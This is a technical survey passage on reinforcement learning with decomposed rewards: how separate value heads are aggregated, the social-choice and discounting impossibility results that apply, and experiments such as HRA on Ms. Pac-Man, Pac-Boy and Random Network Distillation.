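The egalitarian rule illustrates the consequences of doing otherwise. If the rule takes the smallest expected value, it scores each extreme option at 0 but a coin toss between them at 5, although the toss can only deliver an option scored at 0. This violates one of the axioms for choice under uncertainty. If the rule instead takes the smallest value in each outcome and then averages, it scores the toss at 0 and a certain (5, 5) at 5, although each component's expected value is 5 in both cases. This violates the condition on indifference.

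*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a related theorem, which implies that a single reward function generally cannot express the goal of maximising the smallest component. Exceptions include tasks in which the same component has the lowest value under every policy, since only that component then matters. Outside such cases, a designer cannot get this behaviour by training an ordinary agent on a total reward, however that total is chosen.

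### Combining heads as an election

A different objection to the sum comes from programmers who want to reuse parts of agents. If one person writes a learner that finds food and another writes a learner that avoids wolves, nothing guarantees that a point means the same in both. Simpkins and Isbell restate an argument that Bhat, Isbell and Mateas made in 2006, which treats the heads as voters, the actions as candidates and the aggregator as the voting rule. An ideal rule would meet five conditions:

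- **Universality:** it works for any set of heads.
- **Unanimity:** if every head prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the choice between two actions does not depend on a third.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one head's values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single head always gets its way.

Simpkins and Isbell conclude that no rule meets all five when there are three or more actions. Their conclusion rests on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Under the theorem, as stated in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), any rule for three or more alternatives must be a dictatorship if it satisfies unanimity and independence and its combined preferences never run in a circle. Arrow's theorem covers rules that rank all the alternatives, while an aggregator only needs to pick one, but *Social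 Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for picking a single winner.

Arrow's voters submit rankings, whereas heads output numbers, which could also show the strength of a preference. Scale invariance removes this extra information. Suppose the aggregator's choice must stay the same when all of one head's values are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. A head that values action A at 105 and action B at 5 is then equivalent to one that values them at 2 and 1, or at any other two numbers with A higher. The independence condition prevents the aggregator from using a third action to fix the scale. Its choice between A and B is therefore a vote that can depend only on which heads give A the higher value and which give B the higher value.

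A majority vote decides between two actions, but with three it can produce a cycle. Suppose three heads rank the actions A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every action loses to another.

This proof needs the added constant, although Simpkins and Isbell's condition covers only multiplication. If all values are positive, an aggregator can multiply them together. Scaling one head by 10 then scales every product by 10, which leaves the choice unchanged, and the rule also satisfies unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. But the zero point of a reward is often arbitrary too. In a task that never ends, adding 0.1 to a component's reward at every step adds 1 to all its values when $\gamma = 0.9$. This doesn't change which policy is best for that component, but it can change which action has the largest product.

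A plain sum is insensitive to added constants and meets every condition on the list except scale invariance. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses the same theorem for reward models trained on several people's judgements, and observes that designers usually don't state which condition they have given up.

### When the components share a unit

The natural reply is that an agent that sums its components shouldn't be scale invariant. In the lander example, firing near the ground loses 10 points for fuel and earns a bonus of 100. If the designer multiplies the fuel penalty by 20, firing loses 200 points to earn 100, so the agent should coast. An aggregation rule that ignored the new penalty would ignore a change in the task. The heads estimate parts of one reward in the same unit, so the sizes of their estimates carry information that voters in Arrow's theorem cannot express.

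This reply works when someone chose the reward sizes as exchange rates, so that 100 points for landing means a landing is worth ten burns of the engine. It doesn't work for learners that different people wrote separately, or for components left in different physical units, such as metres and seconds. It is doubtful for shaping rewards, because a designer may set the bonus for moving closer to the pad at whatever size makes training fastest, and that size is weak evidence of how much being closer is worth.

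Harsanyi's theorem supports combining the components in a weighted sum, but it doesn't give them a common unit. As Pitis explains, the axioms fix each component's values only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Multiplying one component's values by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives the same combined preferences. Someone must therefore choose the weights, and this choice makes the components comparable.

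### W-learning

In Humphrys's W-learning, which needs no overall reward, the agent takes the favourite action of the head with the most to lose. Each head $i$ estimates its loss, called its W-value, by comparing its own favourite action $a_i$ with the action $a_k$ that the agent takes instead:

$$W_i(s) = Q_i(s,a_i) - Q_i(s,a_k)$$

Humphrys illustrates the competition with a simulated creature that has one learner for finding food and one for hiding in its nest. The hiding learner's W-value is always 9. The food learner's W-value is 10 when the creature is carrying nothing, so the creature looks for food. Once it has food, the food learner's W-value falls to 5 and the creature goes home. Neither learner represents the full routine of fetching food and bringing it back.

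Comparing losses instead of values takes into account how much the choice of action matters to each head. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler rule called Top-Q, which follows the head whose highest-valued action has the largest value. Top-Q could follow a head that gave every action a value of 100, even though the choice makes no difference to that head and its W-value would be zero.

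W-learning still depends on reward scale, since multiplying a head's rewards by 10 multiplies its potential losses by 10. Humphrys used this to strengthen or weaken individual learners while searching for a balanced collection. The rule also counts only the largest loss. If one head would lose 5 under action A and three heads would each lose 4 under action B, the agent takes B, even though the total loss is 12 instead of 5.

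Humphrys describes W-learning as minimising the worst unhappiness, but it does this only among the actions that heads propose. If three actions are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to two heads, the agent picks one of the first two, and one head loses 10. The third action would limit each head's loss to 6, but it is never a candidate because it is neither head's favourite.

The rule also changes what counts as a correct explanation of the agent's choice. A W-learning agent takes the best action for the head whose value would fall the most if another action were taken. Explaining that choice by adding up the differences between component values would describe a calculation the agent never made.

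### Votes and vetoes

The simplest scale-invariant rule gives each head one vote for its highest-valued action. This ignores how much is at stake and makes the result depend on how the designer divides the reward. In the lander's low state, the landing head votes to fire and the fuel head votes to coast, so they tie. If the designer splits the fuel penalty into two equal components, coasting wins by two votes to one and the craft lands hard. The task is unchanged, and an agent that sums the values would still prefer firing by 90 points. Giving points for second and third places uses more of each head's ranking, but then a third action can change the result between two others, which breaks the independence condition.

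Giving every component a veto protects them all instead. *Why Subagents?*, an essay on modelling decision-makers as committees, considers a committee that changes what it has only if the change makes no member worse off. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza and the other prefers mushroom, the committee keeps whichever it already has. The essay argues that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided the preferences aren't circular.

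The veto rule does not depend on the scale of the components and has no dictator. It avoids Arrow's result because it does not rank every pair of options, as Arrow required. An agent using it therefore needs a default action, and the choice of default can determine the outcome. Starting from (0, 0), the rule allows a move to (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), whichever is considered first, and then blocks a move to either of the others. If the lander's default is to coast, the fuel head vetoes every use of the engine and the craft never lands safely. The agent gets stuck much as it does at an attractor, but here every head's value is correct.

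### Nonlinear values inside the heads

Square roots and logarithms also appear in the work of Fatemi and Tavakoli, but for a different purpose. Rewards in Ms. Pac-Man range from 10 for a small pellet to 5,000 for a moving banana, and a network can struggle to learn values of such different sizes. In their method, called orchestrated value mapping, head $j$ stores $\tilde{Q}_j = f_j(Q_j)$, where $f_j$ is a function such as a logarithm that spreads out small values and compresses large ones. Before choosing an action, the aggregator reverses each function and adds the results with weights $\lambda_j$:

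$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j \lambda_j\, f_j^{-1}\!\left(\tilde{Q}_j(s,a)\right)$$

The reversal makes this an ordinary weighted sum. For the function $\log(1+x)$ and the same three options, the two heads store 2.40 and 0 for the first option, 0 and 2.40 for the second, and 1.61 and 1.61 for the compromise. Adding the stored numbers would rank the compromise first, by 3.22 to 2.40. After the reversal, the totals are again 10, 10 and 8, so the compromise ranks last.

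The functions affect learning and can bias the estimates when outcomes are random. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, averaging the stored values and then reversing the function gives about 2.3 instead of the correct 5. Fatemi and Tavakoli therefore average on the original scale first and then update the stored value, using a separate learning rate for each step. Their convergence proof requires the slope of each function to stay between two positive limits and the product of the learning rates to shrink at a suitable pace.

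A logarithm is nearly flat for large values, so it can make them hard to tell apart. Fatemi and Tavakoli tried a function that is logarithmic for small values and linear for larger ones, with one head for positive rewards and one for negative rewards. Across 55 Atari games, it generally beat the worse of the purely logarithmic and ordinary versions in each game and was competitive with the better one.

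They also consider splitting a reward by size, with one component for rewards up to 1, another for rewards up to 10 and a third for rewards up to 100. Each head then learns from numbers between 0 and 1, and the aggregator restores the true sizes with weights of 1, 10 and 100. The weights also magnify errors, so a mistake of 0.05 in the third head shifts the total by 5 points, more than the largest reward the first head receives. Such components may help learning, but because they group rewards by size rather than purpose, a reader can learn little from them about why the agent acted.

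### An arbitrator with its own reward

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas proposed giving up non-dictatorship and putting a "benevolent dictator" in charge of the heads, but they didn't specify how it would decide. Simpkins and Isbell supplied an algorithm called Arbi-Q, which uses several modules, each a separate learner with its own reward. At each step an arbitrator, itself a reinforcement learner, picks a module, the module picks an action, and the agent carries it out. All the modules learn from the result using their own rewards, while the arbitrator learns from a reward that represents the agent's overall goal.

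The arbitrator never uses the modules' values. Multiplying a module's rewards by 10 makes its values larger without changing which action it ranks highest, so the arbitrator's decision problem stays the same.

Simpkins and Isbell tested this in the grid world with the rabbit, the food and the wolf. The food module received 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. The wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every other step. The arbitrator received 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. The comparison method, GM-Sarsa, added the values of modules that learned with Sarsa. Simpkins and Isbell trained both agents once with these rewards and once with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by 10, to imitate a programmer swapping in someone else's module.

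With the original rewards, both methods reached similar scores. With the larger wolf rewards, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score, but Arbi-Q did not. Arbi-Q also learned equally well when its modules used own-greedy updates, because its arbitrator doesn't use the modules' values and so isn't affected when they are overestimated.

The comparison favored Arbi-Q because its arbitrator trained directly on the score that Simpkins and Isbell used to judge the agents, while GM-Sarsa had only the module rewards. The experiment confirms that Arbi-Q is insensitive to scale, which already follows from its design, but it doesn't show that a summing agent with sensibly chosen weights would do worse.

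Arbi-Q's drawback is that someone has to write the extra reward. The values 1, 0.5 and 0 set how much a meal is worth compared with a step survived, and a summing agent needs the same comparison between its components. Simpkins and Isbell say it isn't obvious how to write such a reward, and suggest thinking of it as the score in a video game or asking why the agent pursues its separate goals at all.

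Humphrys had earlier tested a similar design, in which a switch used an overall reward to learn which learner's action to take. In his simulated house, this design scored 13.641 points per 100 steps, compared with 6.285 for a single learner and 8.612 for the best program he wrote by hand. He still went on to look for methods without an overall reward, partly because rewards that cover many goals are hard to design.

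The arbitrator also takes up memory. If it needs the full state, its table for the rabbit has 15,625 × 2 = 31,250 entries, half the 15,625 × 4 = 62,500 that a single learner would need. The modules' own tables take up further memory.

Arbi-Q also gives one module complete control at each step. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that it is unaffected by scale, but found that it learned slowly and settled on worse policies than their own method. In their version of the rabbit's world, the predator follows the rabbit almost constantly, so acting on either the food module or the predator module alone means neglecting the other's goal. The best action is often one that is safe and also leads toward food, but neither module necessarily ranks it first.

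Their alternative, GRACIAS, has an arbitrator that gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in every state and takes the action with the largest weighted sum of the modules' values. The arbitrator learns the weights from an overall reward, so it can reduce the weight of a module whose values are too large. It can therefore choose some compromises that Arbi-Q would miss, such as an option worth (6, 6) against (10, 0) and (0, 10). It still can't choose the option worth (4, 4), because the rule in any one state is a weighted sum.

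In both designs, the component values explain only part of a decision. The food module's values may show why the rabbit went left instead of right once that module was in control, but not why the arbitrator put it in control. That depends on the arbitrator's own values, which predict a single overall reward that isn't split into components. In GRACIAS, a reader would need the weights for the current state as well as the component values, and would still not know why the arbitrator chose those weights.

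### Components with different discount factors

So far, every component has used the same discount factor. A designer might want different ones, for example because a collision matters immediately while wear on a machine matters over years. Pitis shows that adding the components' values can then fail as a way to combine them, even when each value is correct.

His example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Playing earns 0.5 on the play component, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Working earns 0.3 on the work component, which has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted values gives:

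| Plan | Play value | Work value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

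Better training of the heads wouldn't help. Suppose they use the combined-greedy update, each with its own discount factor. If the heads estimate values for an agent that will always work from tomorrow on, playing today totals 3.20 and working today totals 3.00, so the aggregator switches to play. If they estimate values for an agent that will always play, playing today totals 1.00 and working today totals 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the aggregator keeps choosing play. Of these two policies, only always playing is stable, and the heads predict its poor results exactly.

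Pitis turns the example into an impossibility theorem. The theorem assumes Harsanyi's conditions and also requires the agent to be consistent over time, so that its preferences today about tomorrow's actions match the preferences it will have tomorrow. The method of combining must also work for any set of components, and every component must have some influence. When the discount factors may differ, no single Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, can meet all these requirements.

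The core of the proof is short. Let two components have weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and let $\gamma_{\Sigma}$ be the discount factor of the combined reward. Seen from today, tomorrow's values count with weights $w_1\gamma_1$ and $w_2\gamma_2$. Tomorrow, the agent will give them weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ again. The two views agree on every possible future only if

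$$w_1\gamma_1 = w_1\gamma_{\Sigma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\gamma_2 = w_2\gamma_{\Sigma}$$

Neither weight is zero, so all three discount factors must be equal. When they are equal, the impossibility result no longer applies, and the ordinary sum works. Fatemi and Tavakoli's method, for instance, requires all its heads to share one discount factor.

Pitis solves this by letting the weights change over time. The agent keeps one extra number for each component and multiplies that component's weight by its discount factor at every step. After one day, the weights for play and work are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing again before starting work then scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work now scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works as planned.

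The agent is now consistent, but its first day's preferences determine all its later choices. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3% of the weight on work. Pitis suggests letting the weights drift partway back toward their original values at each step, which gives up some consistency so that later preferences also count. In both versions, the agent's choice depends on the changing weights as well as the component values. The heads' values for playing and working are the same on the second day as on the first, but the agent plays on the first day and works on the second.

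## Experiments in games and grid worlds

In HRA, van Seijen and colleagues gave up the guarantee of an optimal policy because they expected separate values to be easier to learn. Tests in small games support this expectation, sometimes by a wide margin. In the same tests, agents also failed in ways that follow from the mathematics. One stopped moving in a maze full of fruit, and another began to lose points as its predictions improved.

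### Fruit collection with the same network

The fruit game on the 10 × 10 grid allows the closest comparison of HRA and DQN, because both use the same network there and differ only in where they measure the training error. The agent starts in a random cell, and each fruit is worth 1 point. An episode ends when the agent has eaten all five fruits or after 300 steps. Van Seijen and colleagues trained both methods on random moves, tested the greedy policy after every episode, and tuned the learning rate and discount factor for each method separately.

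HRA clearly beat DQN. It did better with random-policy heads than with own-greedy heads, whereas DQN did best when trained on the ordinary optimal values. Van Seijen and colleagues also trained DQN on the total value of acting at random, which is what HRA's random-policy heads add up to. Apart from any difference in the tuned discount factors, the two methods then had the same total to learn, and HRA learned it better, so its lead doesn't depend on having an easier total. When the agent eats a fruit, HRA corrects the head for that location, while DQN has only one error for the sum and no information about which part of the sum caused it.

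Van Seijen and colleagues then added knowledge of the game in three steps:

1. Each head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was present. This helped HRA, but DQN got worse with the same reduced network.
2. HRA also received the information that a head can earn nothing more once its fruit is gone. The only remaining input was the agent's position, so van Seijen and colleagues removed the hidden layer and each head became an exact table. Performance jumped.
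3. HRA used one general value function per location, so it could learn about all ten locations from every episode.

Each step improved HRA. Only the first had a DQN counterpart, so the later results compare a neural network with tables that contain a lot of human knowledge. The game also has nothing to avoid, which suits random-policy heads, whose main weakness appears near danger.

### Why the separate values are easier to fit

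Laroche and colleagues isolated the problem of fitting values from the problem of finding a good policy. They calculated exact values for 1,000 random states of a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, and trained a network to reproduce them. The agent then moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest predicted value. Two of the targets were

$$y_{\text{optimal}} = \max_{\text{orders}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,d_1+\dots+d_i} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{own-greedy}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma^{\,D_i}$$

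where $k$ is the number of fruits left, $d_i$ is the length of the $i$-th leg of a route, and $D_i$ is the direct distance from the agent to fruit $i$. The optimal target requires a search over every order of visiting the fruits, and five fruits have 120 orders. The own-greedy target just adds five numbers. If one fruit is a step to the left and another is two steps to the right, the best route is worth 0.9 + 0.9⁴ = 1.56 with $\gamma = 0.9$, while the own-greedy sum is 0.9 + 0.9² = 1.71.

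With exact values, the optimal target gives a much better policy than the own-greedy sum. But after training on only 1,000 examples, the network did better with the own-greedy sum than with the optimal target, and worst with a target that counted the moves needed to collect everything. It learned faster still when it had a separate output for each fruit. These results suggest that learning can be sped up both by choosing a total that is easier to learn and by using a separate error for each fruit. However, the own-greedy agent's performance fell sharply as the discount factor approached 1, because of attractors.

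The own-greedy target ignores the order in which the agent will collect the fruits, which makes it easy to fit but a poor description of what the agent will do.

### Ms. Pac-Man

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eats pellets and avoids four ghosts. A power pellet briefly turns the ghosts blue, and the player can eat them for extra points while they are blue. The game has four maps and over 150 objects. Van Seijen and colleagues converted the screen into 11 channels showing the positions of the different kinds of object. Together, the channels have about $10^{77}$ possible states.

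In Ms. Pac-Man, HRA split the problem into close to 1,800 general value functions, each predicting how readily random movement would take the player's character to one location on one map. Each function had only about 950 possible inputs, covering the character's position and direction, so a table was enough to represent it. HRA started with no functions and created one for each new location it reached. Each object on the screen had its own head, which took the values from the function for the object's current location and multiplied them by a weight.

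Van Seijen and colleagues set the weights by hand: 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, 200 for a fruit, 1,000 for a blue ghost and −1,000 for a dangerous ghost. Only some of these match the game's scoring. A fruit earns between 100 and 5,000 points and a blue ghost between 200 and 1,600, while touching a dangerous ghost costs a life but no points. The total value therefore combined predictions about random movement with the researchers' judgment of what matters, and did not forecast the score.

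Two further heads encouraged exploration and were included in the sum, though neither predicted any reward. One gave every action a random value between 0 and 20 during the first 50 steps, because the agent otherwise tended to repeat the same bad route. The other added a bonus for actions the agent had rarely tried from its current position.

The main comparison was with A3C, a deep learning method that learns a single value for the whole score. The table gives the final scores.

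| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object channels | 2,423 | 589 |
| A3C with pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

The random starts matter because the Atari emulator is deterministic. Researchers usually vary the start by making the agent wait for a random number of moves, but Ms. Pac-Man opens with an inactive period that is longer than the wait, so every game begins the same way. In the second column, each game starts from a random point in a game that a person had played. HRA's score was only 6% lower from these starts, so it had learned to play from situations it hadn't practised. A3C with object channels lost about three quarters of its score.

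HRA also needed less training than A3C, about 150 million frames compared with 800 million. Object positions alone do not explain its lead, since A3C did hardly any better with them than with pixels. But HRA also had the hand-set weights, the ghost penalty, separate tables for each map and two exploration heads. No experiment gave all these advantages to an agent with a single value estimate, so although the whole design worked, it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the rewards.

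Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that other deep learning agents struggled with Ms. Pac-Man because its optimal value function is too complex to compress. Later agents overcame that difficulty without splitting the game's score. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists scores of 243,401 for MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, and 62,596 for a version of R2D2, which learns values directly. It also lists a human score of 6,952, less than half the figure HRA had to beat. HRA's lasting advantage is that it needed much less experience. Agent57 scored 63,994 but trained for at least 78 billion frames, over 500 times as many as HRA.

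### When the ghosts drowned out the last pellets

An early version of HRA improved until it scored about 10,000 points and then got worse. Van Seijen and colleagues examined its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels. Once only a few pellets remained, the ghost heads' values outweighed the pellet heads' values, so the agent avoided the ghosts instead of finishing the level.

This can happen because of how the rewards are weighted. Suppose one pellet is left, and a step toward it raises the prediction for its location from 0.30 to 0.32. With a weight of 10, the step gains 0.2. If the step also raises the prediction for a distant ghost's location from 0.050 to 0.051, it loses 1, because the ghost's weight is −1,000, so the agent moves away from the pellet. If 20 pellets lay in that direction, the step would gain 4 and the agent would take it. Weights that work at the start of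 a level can therefore fail near the end, when few pellets remain.

More training made the sum of the tables a worse guide to action because the ghost predictions spread to locations farther and farther away. This could happen even when each table accurately predicted the results of random movement. Heads that evaluate a random policy also overestimate danger, as in the bridge example.

The solution was to add up the values from the heads for points, rescale that total to between 0 and 1, and then add the values from the ghost heads, with their weight reset to −10. If the rescaling divides by the largest total, the pellet totals of 3.2 and 3.0 in the example become 1 and 0.94. Moving toward the pellet now gains 0.06 and loses 0.01, so the agent makes that move. Scores with this rule kept rising, though more slowly at first than under the old rule, because the older agent's games lasted longer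 and gave it more practice per game.

Because of the rescaling, a pellet counts for more when there are fewer others, even if its own head's output stays the same. Comparing the raw pellet and ghost values would therefore give the wrong idea of which mattered more, and reconstructing the choice would require the scaling factor for that moment. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried different discount factors for the points and the ghosts. Every combination from 0.95 to 0.99 worked well, although higher values tended to be better for the ghosts.

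### The score of 999,990

In a separate experiment, Van Seijen and colleagues added a head that recorded every sequence of actions that completed a level without losing a life. When the agent reached the same level again, this head gave the recorded action a value high enough to override all the other heads. In under 3,000 games, the agent reached 999,990, the maximum score because the counter returns to zero at a million. The highest human score they found was 266,330.

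Van Seijen and colleagues present the memory head as a way to exploit the fixed start, and say that it does not generalise. On a remembered level, the pellet and ghost heads still produce values, but these don't affect the action because the memory head outputs a number large enough to determine it. That number is not a prediction of reward.

Later tests often use "sticky actions" to stop agents from replaying a memorised sequence of moves. The game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, so the sequence soon goes wrong. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), for example, used a repeat probability of 25%.

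### Pac-Boy and the stalled agent

Van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff (2016), in *Improving Scalability of Reinforcement Learning by Separation of Concerns*, tested separate heads on Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man that Laroche and colleagues later used to compare update rules. The maze has 76 open cells. The player always starts in the same one, and each of the other 75 has a 50% chance of holding a fruit worth 1 point. Two ghosts move at random, and touching one costs 10 points. The game ends when the fruit runs out or after 300 steps. The best possible average score is 37.5, and random play scores about −80.

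Each fruit location and each ghost has a head. A ghost head receives only the positions of the player and its own ghost, which makes 76² = 5,776 combinations. Both ghosts behave the same way, so their heads share one table and learn from both ghosts.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the own-greedy agent showed the attractor problem. It went straight to the centre of the maze and stopped. It moved only when a ghost came close, and it still dodged the ghosts perfectly.

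In Laroche and colleagues' experiments, the own-greedy agent was close to optimal with a discount factor of 0.4. Attractors are guaranteed not to exist only up to 1/3, but 0.4 is still below 1/2, the value at which an agent can get stuck against a wall. The low discount factor made the agent head for the nearest fruit, which is a good rule in a maze where half the cells contain one. The table shows their other results.

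| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Own-greedy heads, discount 0.4 | Near optimal |
| Combined-greedy heads, discount 0.9 | Near optimal |
| Random-policy heads, discount 0.9 | Better than DQN, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| DQN | Far from optimal, sometimes touched ghosts |
| Own-greedy heads, discount 0.9 | Barely better than the linear learner |
| Linear learner with one total value | Worst |

The own-greedy agent with the low discount factor learned slightly faster than the combined-greedy one and usually finished about 20 turns sooner. DQN may have touched ghosts partly because it used clipped rewards. Clipping normally limits every reward to between −1 and 1, so the penalty for touching a ghost is no larger than the reward for a fruit. In the 2016 experiment, a version of DQN that could handle the full penalty ended with a similar score, but it was much more cautious and took far longer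 to collect the fruit.

Laroche and colleagues appear to name the wrong method in one sentence of their discussion. They write that "empathic" planning, their term for the combined-greedy update, could not reliably collect the last fruits because of fear of distant ghosts, and that this led to HRA's normalisation. But HRA used random-policy heads in Ms. Pac-Man, and the argument fits "agnostic" planning, their term for the random-policy update. They then add that empathic planning "also" struggled with the last fruits, which makes sense only if the earlier sentence was about another method. Despite this difficulty, the combined-greedy agent came close to the best score.

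### Noisy rewards

Laroche and colleagues then added random noise to each head's reward at every step. The noise averaged zero, so the correct values stayed the same, but the heads had to learn them from less reliable data. The combined-greedy agent did better than the own-greedy agent even when its noise had 100 times the variance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 compared with 0.01 for the own-greedy agent.

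The own-greedy agent is vulnerable to noise because its discount factor is low. A fruit that it can eat on its sixth move is worth 0.4⁵ = 0.01, about the same size as the smaller noise, so the agent can reliably detect only nearby fruit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same fruit would be worth 0.59, but raising the discount factor would bring the attractors back. A low discount factor can therefore remedy attractors when rewards are close together and exact, as they are in the original Pac-Boy.

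### What the separate errors contribute in Pac-Boy

The linear learner at the bottom of the table is a useful control because it could have represented exactly the same total values as the heads combined. It received the inputs of all the heads joined into one list of 17,252 binary features and multiplied each by a learned weight. About 40 features were on at any moment, one for each active head. Adding up their weights is the same calculation as looking up a value in each active head's table and summing the results.

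When the agent ate a fruit unexpectedly, the linear learner used a single error for the total to adjust all 40 active weights. The separate heads adjusted the value for that fruit without giving the others credit for it. In the 2016 experiment, the linear learner also had a discount factor of 0.9 while the heads had 0.4, which could also explain its poor result. That explanation is unlikely, because Laroche and colleagues' combined-greedy heads reached a near-optimal policy within 10 of the 50 training periods with a discount factor of 0.9.

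The 2016 experiment also tested whether heads could learn before they joined the full agent. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Romoff trained the fruit heads, the ghost heads or both while the player moved at random, then used them in the complete game. This pretraining gave the agent a clear advantage at the start. Own-greedy heads suit reuse because their targets don't depend on the other heads. A combined-greedy head would have to relearn its values, since the new aggregator would choose different actions.

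### One learner for each bodily need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) studied a simulated animal with four needs, such as food and water. The resource for each need was concentrated in a different corner of a grid. Each need had an internal level that started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step, and the animal had to keep all four levels close to 5. It observed its four levels and the resources in the nine cells around it. It was trained in a single run of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels were falling.

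Dulberg and colleagues compared a DQN that learned one total value with a modular agent that had a separate DQN for each need and added their values. Each module received the full input and learned as if the agent would next take the action with the highest value in that module. Both agents had about 1.09 million trainable parameters and a discount factor of 0.5, chosen because it worked best for the single DQN. This discount factor is also low enough to reduce the kind of stalling that occurred in Pac-Boy.

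The modular agent needed almost no planned exploration. The single DQN improved when it started with a long period of random actions, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent matched or beat the best single DQNs with just one random step at the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that competition between the needs produces exploration. When the agent goes to find water, the food module gets experience of places the agent would not have visited for food.

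Halfway through another test, one of each agent's four internal levels was fixed at 20, far above anything in training. The modular agent kept the other three levels balanced, while the single DQN lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The two agents' rewards complicate both results. Each reward was the drop in a quantity called drive from one step to the next. If $d_i$ is the distance of need $i$ from its target, the drives were

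$$\text{single DQN:}\quad \sqrt{d_1^4+d_2^4+d_3^4+d_4^4} \qquad\qquad \text{module } i\text{:}\quad \sqrt{d_i^4}=d_i^2$$

The modules' rewards don't add up to the reward of the single DQN. If all four needs are 2 units from their targets, the single DQN's drive is 8 and the modules' drives total 16. If one need is 4 units off and the rest are on target, both figures are 16. The second case is therefore much worse under the single DQN's reward but no worse under the modules' rewards. Dulberg and colleagues scored the agents on total distance from the targets, which is 8 in the first case and 4 in the second. In this example, the score ranks the two cases in the opposite order to the reward that the single DQN was trained to maximise. Every measure is at its best when all needs are on target, so the difference matters mostly while the animal is out of balance.

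The drive formula matters a great deal when one level is fixed at 20. That fourth need is then 15 units from its target, which contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 under the square root. Correcting another need that is 1 unit off lowers the drive from $\sqrt{50{,}626}$ to $\sqrt{50{,}625}$, which gives the single DQN a reward of about 0.002. If the fourth need were on target, the same correction would earn 1. In the modular agent, the module for the corrected need receives the full reward of 1 in either case. The formula alone could therefore explain much of the single DQN's failure, because the DQN received almost no reward for correcting the other needs. Giving the single DQN the sum of the modules' rewards would have tested the effect of separate learners more directly.

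The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), covers a wider range of environments. It again reports that modular agents explore on their own and cope better with change. It also finds that they keep their needs in balance as the number of needs grows. It attributes the last two benefits to the built-in exploration and to more efficient representations.

### Separate values for score and novelty

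Some games offer so few rewards that random play may never find one. A common remedy is to add a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In Random Network Distillation, Burda and colleagues train one network to predict the output of a second network whose random weights stay fixed. The prediction error is usually high for screens unlike those seen before, so it can serve as a novelty reward.

Burda and colleagues gave the critic one head for the game score and another for novelty, and added the two values. One reason was that the value of future points should stop at "game over", while the value of future novelty should carry over into the next game. If points carried over, the agent could collect a reward near the beginning, end the game deliberately and start again. If novelty didn't carry over, the agent would be too cautious about risky moves, because it would ignore the new places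 it could still discover in the next game.

The separate heads also allowed different discount factors. Pitis showed that using different discount factors can make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time, but it helped in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards may be hundreds of steps apart. Raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but also raising the one for novelty made it worse. The final agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without a novelty reward and 4,753 for an average person.

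Burda and colleagues also expected two value heads to help when both rewards were counted only until the game ended and had the same discount factor, but a single head did slightly better. Separate values were useful because they allowed the two rewards to be treated differently, but separating them brought no benefit by itself.

The separate value estimate for the score did help describe the agent's behaviour. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, according to this estimate, it often began doing dangerous things repeatedly, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely encountered them.

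Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a common test set, uses two complete networks instead of two heads. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues combine their values as

$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{score}}(s,a) + \beta\, Q_{\text{novelty}}(s,a)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts. The agent learns 32 policies with different combinations of $\beta$ and discount factor. For each policy, both networks learn about the action with the highest combined value, so this is a form of the combined-greedy update. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that, under simple gradient descent, learning the two values separately is equivalent to learning their weighted sum. In practice, each network can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward.

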